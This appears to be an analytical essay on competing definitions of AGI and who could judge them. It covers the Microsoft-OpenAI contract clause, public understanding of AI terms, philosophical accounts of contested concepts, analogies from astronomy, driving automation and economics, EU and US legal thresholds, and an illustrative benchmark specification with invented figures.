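The criterion changed as people retold it. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* replaced the ability to generate the profits with actually generating them. In Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, a writer who could not open the original article assumed that the profits were annual and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever". If OpenAI made a steady $10 billion a year, it would reach a total of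 $100 billion in ten years but would never make $100 billion in a single year. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, attributes the threshold to Microsoft alone and lists it among definitions of AI's transformative impact on society, although it began as a condition about paying investors.

Journalists also altered the charter's definition. Nolan paraphrases it as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This version is easier to meet because it drops autonomy and physical work and lets a machine qualify by equalling people instead of outperforming them. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* moves the word "most", so that AGI outperforms *most humans* at valuable work instead of humans at most valuable work. The columnist then asks what "most people"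 means, a fair question about the paraphrase that doesn't apply to the charter's wording.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in a joint statement that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They gave the panel one sentence, as TechRadar noted, and did not say who would sit on it or what standard it would apply. In another joint statement on 27 February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Neither statement gave the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the profit threshold.

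Two months later the companies replaced these arrangements with an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Under it, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, though the announcement does not mention AGI. The Decoder reported that the clause was gone, and Brockman said in September that the contract no longer depended on AGI.

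The published terms show what a declaration would have changed:

| | Effect of a verified declaration, October 2025 terms | Who would benefit | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends | OpenAI | Runs through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to license and host OpenAI's models | End | OpenAI | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
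| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ends, if it has not already expired after 2030 | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Continues through 2032 | Neither | Continues through 2032 |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | Lapse | Microsoft | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI therefore had more to gain from a declaration of AGI than Microsoft did. But it had less to gain than before, because Microsoft would keep its licence even for post-AGI models. Nolan reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. In return for greater certainty, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could complete a restructuring it needed to raise money. Under the April terms, a declaration has no stated effect on payments or licences.

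None of this shows why anyone at either company held a particular view of AGI. People with a financial interest in a claim may still be right. Their interest is a reason to check the claim, but here it could not be checked because AGI had not been defined.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives several examples:

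- In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which people had treated as a stand-in for thinking. Chess then mattered much less in discussions of intelligence.
- In 2015 an image-recognition model classified objects more accurately than the estimated human level.
- Between 2015 and 2017 AlphaGo defeated the world's best players at Go, a more complex game than chess.
- In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, and the achievement "barely made the news".

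The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people do this to keep humanity special, by reclassifying whatever a machine has just learned to do as merely mechanical. That may explain some of the reactions, but Deep Blue's victory also gave people a good reason to change their minds by showing that a machine can play top-level chess without broad intelligence. The response in 2025 may have been muted simply because many people had by then been chatting with language models for more than two years.

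Huxiu's article argues that the amount of disagreement over whether GPT-6 is AGI shows that it is not, because the dispute would be over if AI had really crossed the threshold. By this reasoning, one critic with a strict enough definition could stop any system from ever qualifying.

### Lower and vaguer standards

Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

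Definitions can shape public accounts of AI progress by becoming less demanding. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI originally meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. That original meaning is doubtful because the article dates the term to the mid-twentieth century, decades before its earliest known use in 1997. The article may be describing the general ambitions of early AI research. But some definitions have clearly become narrower, and the 2026 forecasting panel left out the physical work that the 2019 survey of researchers had included.

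A company can also set a goal and decide later what would meet it. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. According to Huxiu, Altman said around the time of Astra's launch that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Measuring that percentage requires a defined endpoint, and Huxiu does not report one.

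### When a change of standard is fair

People who change a standard after seeing a result may have learned something, or they may be protecting a conclusion. One test is whether their reason for the change would be equally good if the result had gone the other way.

An objection to a test of intelligence is fair if it would apply whatever the result. If a model passes an exam and a critic objects that the questions had leaked, the objection is fair because the leak would be a fault even if the model had failed. It is also fair to drop chess as a test of general intelligence, because a program that plays brilliantly and does nothing else exposes the test's weakness whether or not it beats Kasparov. Dropping physical work because robots are bad at it is unfair, since that reason would not exist if robots were good at it. A researcher who wants to study thinking without bodies has a better reason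 to exclude physical work, but should then say that the claim covers only cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's o3 model did far better than earlier models on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and some researchers saw a breakthrough towards AGI. The computer scientist Ben Recht objected in Science News that the puzzles are "so specific and weird", an objection that would apply equally if o3 had failed them. Others could point to the cost, which Chollet put at about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in another. The cost is worth knowing, but it is a fair objection only from people who had already required AI to be affordable. Those who first raised it after seeing the score were changing their standard.

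Nobody can observe a result that didn't happen, so the best evidence is what people wrote beforehand. According to Huxiu, ARC Prize had expected AI to stay clumsy at unfamiliar puzzles even after learning to solve them, and people to remain more efficient for a long time. Because ARC Prize had stated this expectation in advance, Astra's efficient play in OpenAI's own harness clearly showed that the expectation was wrong.

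Revising a definition of human-level intelligence, even for good reason, doesn't change whether a system met the earlier one. A friend of a Scientific American writer remarked that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. If so, a system can meet the standard of 1995 but fail a better one from 2026, and an accurate report would mention both results.

### What audiences understand

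Experiments show that the name of a technology affects how people judge it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues randomly assigned 397 people, most of them British, to one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". Participants rated their term on several qualities, with no further description of the system.

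| Quality | Share of the variation in ratings that the term explained |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Humanlike qualities | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

People saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most other terms, and as more competent than an "algorithm" or an "automated system". Some of the larger effects are unsurprising, since a computer is easier to picture than machine learning.

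The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, and the term used for it made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, no other term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, and the margins of error rule out differences much above 0.4. The task mattered far more, with participants rating the systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suggest that when participants explicitly compare a system with people, they may treat every term as simply "not a human". If so, a headline about AI beating doctors might leave much the same impression with "algorithm" in place of "AI", though they did not test headlines.

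In their second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work made by either a human manager or a system described with one of six terms. Overall, people considered an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted both more. When the decision was which machine part a factory worker should check, people trusted most of the systems significantly less than a human manager, but not the "computer program" or the "robot". Only about 44 people saw each combination of term and task, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

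None of the ten terms was "AGI", so the experiments cannot show what the label adds to a story. Surveys come closer to the question without quite asking it:

- Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.
- In April 2026 YouGov found that 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for. Among people who use AI every day, the figure was 41%.
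- At NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, nablatheta, in *My hobby*, asked 38 attendees in 2024 what "AGI" stands for, and 63% knew. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, and knowing the words behind the letters is not the same as having a definition.

The blogger behind the conference survey also paid for polls of the general public about AGI. The question described superhuman AI without using the term "AGI". The share of Americans who thought such AI would ever be possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later, but this is weak evidence of what people think about human-level systems. The post does not give the polls' sample size or name the pollster.

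None of these surveys measured what a representative sample of people takes "AGI" to mean. On news coverage, the Centre for Future Generations collects figures showing that articles about AI have multiplied, but article counts cannot show whether reporters say whose definition of AGI they are using.

What people picture when asked about AI may affect their answers as much as the term used. In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had been thinking of (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Of those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The survey cannot establish Second Raven's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers,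 because people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention societal effects such as lost jobs when the interviewer asked them to explain.

Pollsters get clearer answers when they name the task and the people AI is being compared with. In *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov asked Americans how capable AI would be in ten years compared with professionals in different jobs. For translation, 57% expected AI to be better. For diagnosing medical conditions, 32% expected it to be better and 32% worse. A single question about human-level AI would have hidden this difference between jobs.

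### Inflated claims and constant denial

Critics of AGI claims worry that the public will credit AI with powers it lacks. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry's promoters and those who warn of human extinction both sustain a vision of AI as supremely capable. Recht told Science News that a focus on imminent AGI could obscure what AI is already doing to society. The practical danger is that people will trust AI too much. For example, a manager who reads that AI has reached human level may stop checking its work with patients, even though the claim was based on exam questions.

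Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether apocalyptic warnings about AI distract people from its present harms and found that concern about those harms persisted, the University of Zurich reported in 2025. They studied warnings of catastrophe, so their result doesn't show whether announcements of AGI make people overestimate today's products.

Dismissing every advance as not real intelligence is also harmful, because people may conclude that they have nothing to prepare for. A college that trains translators needs to know how good machine translation will be when its students graduate, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the software understands poetry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

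The Centre for Future Generations found both exaggeration, such as inflated company valuations, and real progress, such as advances in mathematics and biology. It advises anyone judging AI's potential impact to look at the technology's greatest strengths, because people can choose to use it only where it works well. A laboratory that uses AI to predict protein structures loses nothing if the same model can't count the letters in a word. This advice suits someone planning for change in an industry, but a hospital choosing a system to work without supervision should look first at the system's failures.

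## Who could set and judge shared criteria

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts that people dispute endlessly without being confused or stubborn, such as art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. To introduce them, Gallie compared two disagreements about a picture. A laboratory could settle whether it was painted in oils or tempera, because both sides agree on what those words mean. But people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may agree on every fact about it and still not settle the question.

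Gallie invented a championship to show how this can happen. The game resembles skittles but has no scoring or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and a third on spin. Each has supporters who call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. More matches would not settle which team is best, because the supporters disagree about what good play is.

He listed seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Intelligence" meets some more clearly than others:

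| Condition | Does "intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes, since "intelligent" is praise as well as description |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as reasoning, memory and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, as the different weights for memory show |
| What counts can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as happened with chess |
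| Users know that others apply the term differently, and defend their own use | Mostly |
| All users accept the authority of an original example | Partly |
| Competition between the uses helps to sustain or improve the achievement | Possibly |

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers the original example the key to the whole theory. The obvious original example for intelligence is the human mind, which Chollet, Hendrycks and Chen all use as their reference point. But Legg and Hutter's formula does not mention people. Gallie's teams are also trying to play as the original team did, whereas many AI developers do not want to build something that thinks as people do. The condition that there be an original example therefore fits "human-level intelligence" better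 than "intelligence".

Competition between definitions has probably helped research. Chollet's objection that skill can come merely from practice led to puzzles that test something other benchmarks had missed. But Gallie warned that such competition can do too much harm, for example if the championship he imagined split the players and supporters into savage political camps. When a contract or a criminal law uses a contested word, the harm falls on the people who have to obey it.

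Some of the dispute over AGI is confusion. Gallie advised asking whether the parties are claiming the same achievement, since a team that aims to bowl fast and one that aims to bowl straight need not be rivals. Agüera y Arcas could be right about the range of today's systems and Bach about how inefficiently they learn, and they would still disagree about whether range or efficient learning should be called AGI.

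People can share criteria without agreeing on what human-level intelligence is. In Gallie's bowling game, a speed gun would show everyone which team bowled fastest, including people who think speed is overrated. Medicine already works this way. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, observes that medical educators argue about what "competence" means and rarely agree, yet medical boards still set exams and license doctors.

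### Replacing a vague concept with a precise one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists his four requirements for the new concept: it should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three allow. The similarity does not have to be perfect. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it was more useful to them.

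Carnap wanted people to explain informally which use of a concept they had in mind before replacing it. His work on "confirmed" shows why. Suppose that a positive test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 (invented figures). The test has confirmed the diagnosis in the sense of making it more likely, but not in the sense of making it likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, philosophers who confused these two senses could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap removed the paradox by defining each sense separately.

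He also held that no explication is the correct one, and that the same concept can have several explications for different purposes. On this view, "Which definition of AGI is right?" is a poor question until someone specifies what the definition is for.

Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the original problem. The objection is fair here, since someone who wants to know whether a machine really thinks will learn little from its passing eight tests out of ten. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the terms are exact. That is doubtful for the question of whether a machine thinks, but the narrower answer that tests give is usually enough for a hospital or a tax office.

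### Four purposes that pull apart

Aguilera Briones names four purposes that a definition of AGI could serve:

| Purpose | What the definition needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Words that many people use for roughly the same thing | A sharp boundary |
| Forecasting | A measurable quantity with a trend | Acceptance as a public standard |
| Early warning of risk | A trigger that goes off before the harm | A low rate of false alarms |
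| Public verdict | A result that independent judges agree on and interested parties cannot steer | Speed |

The Levels of AGI are useful vocabulary because people can call a system "general but still weak" and be understood. A court could not use them to decide a case, since they require a system to do "most" cognitive tasks but set no threshold for "most". METR's time horizon suits forecasting because it has risen steadily for years, but no particular number of hours marks human-level intelligence.

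Early warning and public verdicts are the two uses that conflict most. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A broad criterion flags 95 of them and 270 harmless models, so only 26% of its alarms are correct. A narrow criterion flags 60 of the dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so 87% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 40 dangerous models. The broad criterion is clearly better if an alarm leads to a month of extra testing, but most people would want the narrow one if an alarm leads to a front-page announcement or a prison sentence.

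A definition designed to judge whether a system has reached human-level intelligence can also give no warning of dangerous abilities. Under the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose, a system with a severe memory problem would not match human generality, however good it was at breaking into computers. OpenAI took cybersecurity precautions for Astra without having to wait for a verdict on whether it was AGI.

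### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones built a framework for one of these purposes, the public verdict. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testable:** competent judges could agree on whether a system has met it.
- **Broad:** it requires ability across different fields, which nobody can trim after seeing the results.
- **Clear on autonomy:** it states whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
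- **Clear on comparison:** it specifies the people or standard that the system has to match.
- **Stable:** the same rule gives comparable results over time, and changes are on record.

| What the definition counts | Example scored | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
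| Economic work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test profile | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is that nobody should fix a threshold. It rates low on testability and has no other ratings. None of the five families rates high on stability. ARC-AGI has a lower stability rating because its second version was much harder than the first, so scores on the two are not comparable, although its designers made the change openly and for good reasons.

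The kind of definition that most easily supports an announcement of AGI also has the lowest ratings. Such an announcement could still be true, because the ratings measure whether a definition could settle an argument in public, not whether it captures what people mean by intelligence.

Aguilera Briones separately audits who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. The audit is not scored, since an interest in the outcome does not make a definition wrong. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, could gain financially from either announcing AGI or delaying the announcement, named nobody to certify it and disclosed no procedure for changing the definition. ARC-AGI has a nonprofit sponsor and public versions, but its designers still control the tasks.

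The same questions apply to the risk thresholds that companies set for themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision on advice from an internal group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the rules. Anthropic's equivalent policy adds risk reports, a public record of changes and a stated aim to have outsiders review them. Neither company gives the affected public a role in these decisions.

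Most governments are what Aguilera Briones calls "definition-takers", which regulate and buy AI using thresholds that others wrote. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.1% of global investment in AI, so they are unlikely to write the benchmarks that everyone else adopts. It would be cheaper for them to employ enough specialists to challenge an imported definition, record where it fits local needs badly and refuse particular revisions.

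The main limit of the framework is that Aguilera Briones wrote the criteria, picked the definitions and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and provides rules others could use to repeat the exercise. At least one rating looks open to dispute. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is rated "high" for testability, although two graders can give the same system different totals, and another scorer following the framework's rules might well have chosen "partial". The table remains one person's informed opinion until several people have scored the same definitions independently.

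### Planets, cars and recessions

Other fields have had to fix a disputed term, and three of them chose different methods.

Astronomers voted on the definition of "planet" in 2006. They had found objects beyond Neptune that were similar to Pluto, and they had no official definition for deciding whether these were planets. According to *Pluto Demoted*, a Space.com report, one committee of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) failed for a year to produce a definition, and members rewrote a second committee's proposal before the vote. They argued until the last moment, then voted by raising yellow cards. Astronomy's *It's official* (2006) reports that the decision against Pluto passed by a wide margin.

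The IAU (2006) defines a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. The definition is a good example of explication because it gave a clear answer for all nine familiar planets and kept eight of them. Mike Brown, whose own discovery could have become the tenth planet under a different definition, called the decision scientifically good.

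The IAU's procedure for defining "planet" drew more criticism than the definition deserved. Only members in the room could vote, and Zeus News' *Resolution 5A* puts the turnout at under 4% of the world's astronomers and planetary scientists. The definition also gives no figure for how clear a neighbourhood has to be, and a footnote to the resolution left borderline objects to a process that would be set up later. Astronomers could live with these gaps because little depended on the answer, and nobody lost a licence or large sums of money over it.

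SAE International, an engineering association, first published its scale of six levels of driving automation in 2014. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its stated conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. Regulators have found these levels useful because they specify who is responsible for watching the road. Crash-reporting rules in the United States, for example, treat Level 2 separately from the levels above it.

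The scale misleads people who read it as a measure of quality. A slow shuttle that circles one campus without a driver is at Level 4, while a system that can steer on most of a country's roads under supervision is at Level 2. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so the level does not measure how often the feature fails. Tesla was also able to sell a Level 2 system under the name "Full Self-Driving" despite the scale. Morris and colleagues hoped that their Levels of AGI would be useful in the way the driving levels have been, but a company could misuse them in the same way.

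In the United States, a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, decides when recessions begin and end. They define a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. They have no formula for weighing depth, spread and length, and in 2020 they counted a two-month slump as a recession because it was so deep and widespread. Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling output, but the 2001 recession doesn't meet it in the revised figures.

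The committee has little to gain from either answer and explains its decisions in public, but it decides slowly. Millions of people had already noticed the recession that began in December 2007 when the committee announced it in December 2008.

Claudia Sahm proposed a separate rule to identify recessions faster than the committee does. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. She meant it to trigger payments to households early in a downturn. In the summer of 2024 it gave a false alarm while the economy kept growing. Such an error is more tolerable in an early warning than in an official ruling. Economics therefore has two working criteria for a recession, each suited to a different purpose.

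A committee on AGI would have a harder task than the one on recessions. Economists broadly agree on what a recession is and can test their judgement against decades of past cases, but there is no agreed past case of AGI.

### Indicators, panels and a list fixed in advance

AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, although people have proposed tests for decades. One would require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and another would require it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Three recent approaches differ mainly in who judges.

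The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each area has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings, for systems of late 2024, were all Level 2 or 3.

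An intergovernmental body has no product to sell, so it does better than any company on the audit's question about conflicts of interest. The indicators also cover robots, which most AI benchmarks leave out, and they have no total score that could become a headline. But the ratings depend on expert judgement wherever good tests are missing, and they go out of date quickly. They were more than six months old when the OECD published them, and GPT-5 came out two months later. The indicators are therefore more useful to a ministry planning school curricula for the next decade than to a journalist checking a claim about a model released last week.

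Independent panels can move faster, and OpenAI and Microsoft planned to use one for their contract. A majority vote can improve accuracy when the question has a right answer and the members' errors are independent. If each of nine experts has a 70% chance of judging such a question correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But when the members disagree about what AGI means, the result depends on who was chosen for the panel. For example, a panel of nine with five members who share Agüera y Arcas's view would have declared AGI years ago.

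A panel therefore needs written criteria before it meets and access to the exact system it is judging. It should publish its reasons and any dissent, so that outsiders can tell whether members disagree about the evidence or the definition. In August 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its job is to summarise evidence, not to judge particular systems.

The third approach is to fix the tasks in advance. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AGI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks as the basis for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They include:

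- following the plot of a new film and answering questions about the characters' motives
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or making discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

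Marcus and Brundage would treat meeting eight of the ten criteria as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to them when Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

Marcus and Brundage expected different results, and they wrote this list together before either could know the outcome. If one of them now added to the ten tasks or dropped one, everyone would notice. Neither the OECD nor an appointed panel can easily match these advantages.

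Its weak point is the standard it sets, because three of the ten tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight. Whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer is a matter of taste, so the result could depend on the judges. Hardly any human could pass, since few people can draft legal briefs, write long programs without a bug and also formalise proofs. Failing would therefore not show that a system is below human level, though passing would be impressive evidence of breadth.

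### Whether to stop using the term

Some researchers think AGI is a bad goal and that better criteria would only make it look respectable. In a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the goal creates an illusion of consensus, because people who all say they are working towards AGI may want different things. They also think it encourages weak science, hides choices about values behind technical language, lets researchers postpone deciding what "general" should cover, and keeps most of the people AI will affect out of the decision. They recommend more specific and more varied goals that more people have helped to choose.

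Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a second argument the same year in *AGI is not a milestone*, concluding that businesses and governments can learn nothing about what to do next from a declaration of AGI. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test clearly worked and immediately changed the balance of power. They expect no such event with AGI. They think its economic effects will be gradual, whatever the laboratories announce, because companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

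In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the human level as a natural place to draw a line. He argues that AI that can do fewer things than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, while AI that can do almost everything people can would be more like extra workers. It could also do the research that produces better AI. Todd thinks this could change the rate of economic growth, which stayed more or less steady through the arrival of electricity and the internet. He worries that if people call today's systems AGI, the public will conclude that AGI is nothing special and stop preparing for it.

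Arithmetic supports part of Todd's case. If AI does 90% of a project, people still have a tenth of the original work to do. At 99% they have a hundredth, and at 100% the project no longer has to wait for them. The last few tasks therefore matter out of proportion to their number. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a finished project may still have to wait for customers, regulators and building sites, none of which depend on whether the AI is general.

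The two sides agree more than they appear to, since Todd would also ideally have people replace "AGI" with something more precise. He points to forecasters who use milestones such as an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace all the programmers on an AI company's leading project. His own list includes AI that can automate AI research, do most remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person, or build its own chips and solar panels. He concedes that such phrases are less catchy, and that a system could transform science while being useless at most other jobs. In that case, a policy triggered only by AGI would take effect too late.

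Todd hardly disputes the strong case against using AGI as a trigger. The case against using the term at all is weaker, because people will keep asking whether machines can do everything humans can, and they need a name for that ability.

### How laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act regulates general AI without mentioning AGI or human intelligence. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models on the market, not with people.

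Comparing capabilities takes time, so Article 51 adds a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

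$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is nearly four times the threshold. People can do this calculation without agreeing on what intelligence is, and a regulator can check it against the company's records.

Computation is only a stand-in for ability, however, and the relationship between the two changes over time. If developers find ways to train an equally capable model with half the computation each year (an invented rate), one that needed $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the first year would need only $10^{25}$ two years later and would no longer exceed the threshold. The Act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Like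 Sahm's rule, the threshold serves as an alarm that helps officials decide where to look.

Two American bills use nearly the same comparison with human abilities to define different terms, AGI and superintelligence. A Senate bill from July 2025 would set up a committee to study AGI and national defence. According to BillTrack50, it defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

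Most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond people, but the sponsors' summary of the bill also includes systems that only equal them. This difference is easy to miss. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' argument that language models already have human-level intelligence could conclude that the sponsors' definition covers models on sale today.

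A loose definition does little harm in the first bill, because at worst a committee would study the wrong thing. It matters more in the second, where violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The ban also reaches systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

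Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. The bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If so, AI alone had raised the pace by at least half, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly". The bill does not qualify "automate" in this way. A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" means automating all of it, which no system had been shown to do. The wording allows both readings, and under one of them several of the world's largest companies would be committing a crime.

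The sponsors have reason to want such breadth, because they aim to stop development before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a warning that early will sometimes be a false alarm. But the penalties they attach to it are suited to a definite finding, and according to Reason they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The EU's presumption is also broad, but a company that meets it has to notify officials, assess risks and report serious incidents, and it can contest the classification.

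In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This is closer to what Todd recommends, since it names one ability rather than general intelligence. The new bill would still need to define the term, which the existing bill uses once without explaining. Engineers at every large AI company already use AI to write code for the next model, so a workable law would have to state how much of that work a system may do and who measures it.

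## A worked benchmark specification and how to report its result

A law or contract that depends on whether AI has reached human level needs a test whose result two strangers would interpret the same way. A complete specification of that test has to settle about a dozen choices, including which people, tasks and conditions to use.

The specification below, HL-1, is an illustration with invented numbers and results, and no organisation uses it. Its plan follows the framework of Burnell and colleagues, who explain how to compare a system with people but do not set a pass mark.

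### Every field filled in

| Field | Value in HL-1 | Alternative rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a company may advertise a system as "human-level" | A warning of danger would need a looser trigger and could tolerate more false alarms. |
| System and harness | Heron 3, the version on sale on 1 October 2026, with its built-in memory but no web access or code tools | A harness that discarded its reasoning between steps would handicap it, since people remember theirs. |
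| Abilities covered | The ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' framework, with 40 unpublished tasks each, using text, pictures and sound | A list of paid jobs would let wages and licensing laws affect the result. |
| Reference group | 1,000 adults aged 25 to 64 who finished upper secondary school, otherwise representative of the population | A team of experts would set a standard that no single person meets. |
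| Conditions | Same instructions, time limits and note-taking for all; a full run costs at most $1,000, one participant's pay | Without a spending limit, a developer could buy a pass with computing power. |
| Required reliability | Each task has three variants, and a person or system gets credit only for solving all three | Credit for a single success would hide occasional failures. |
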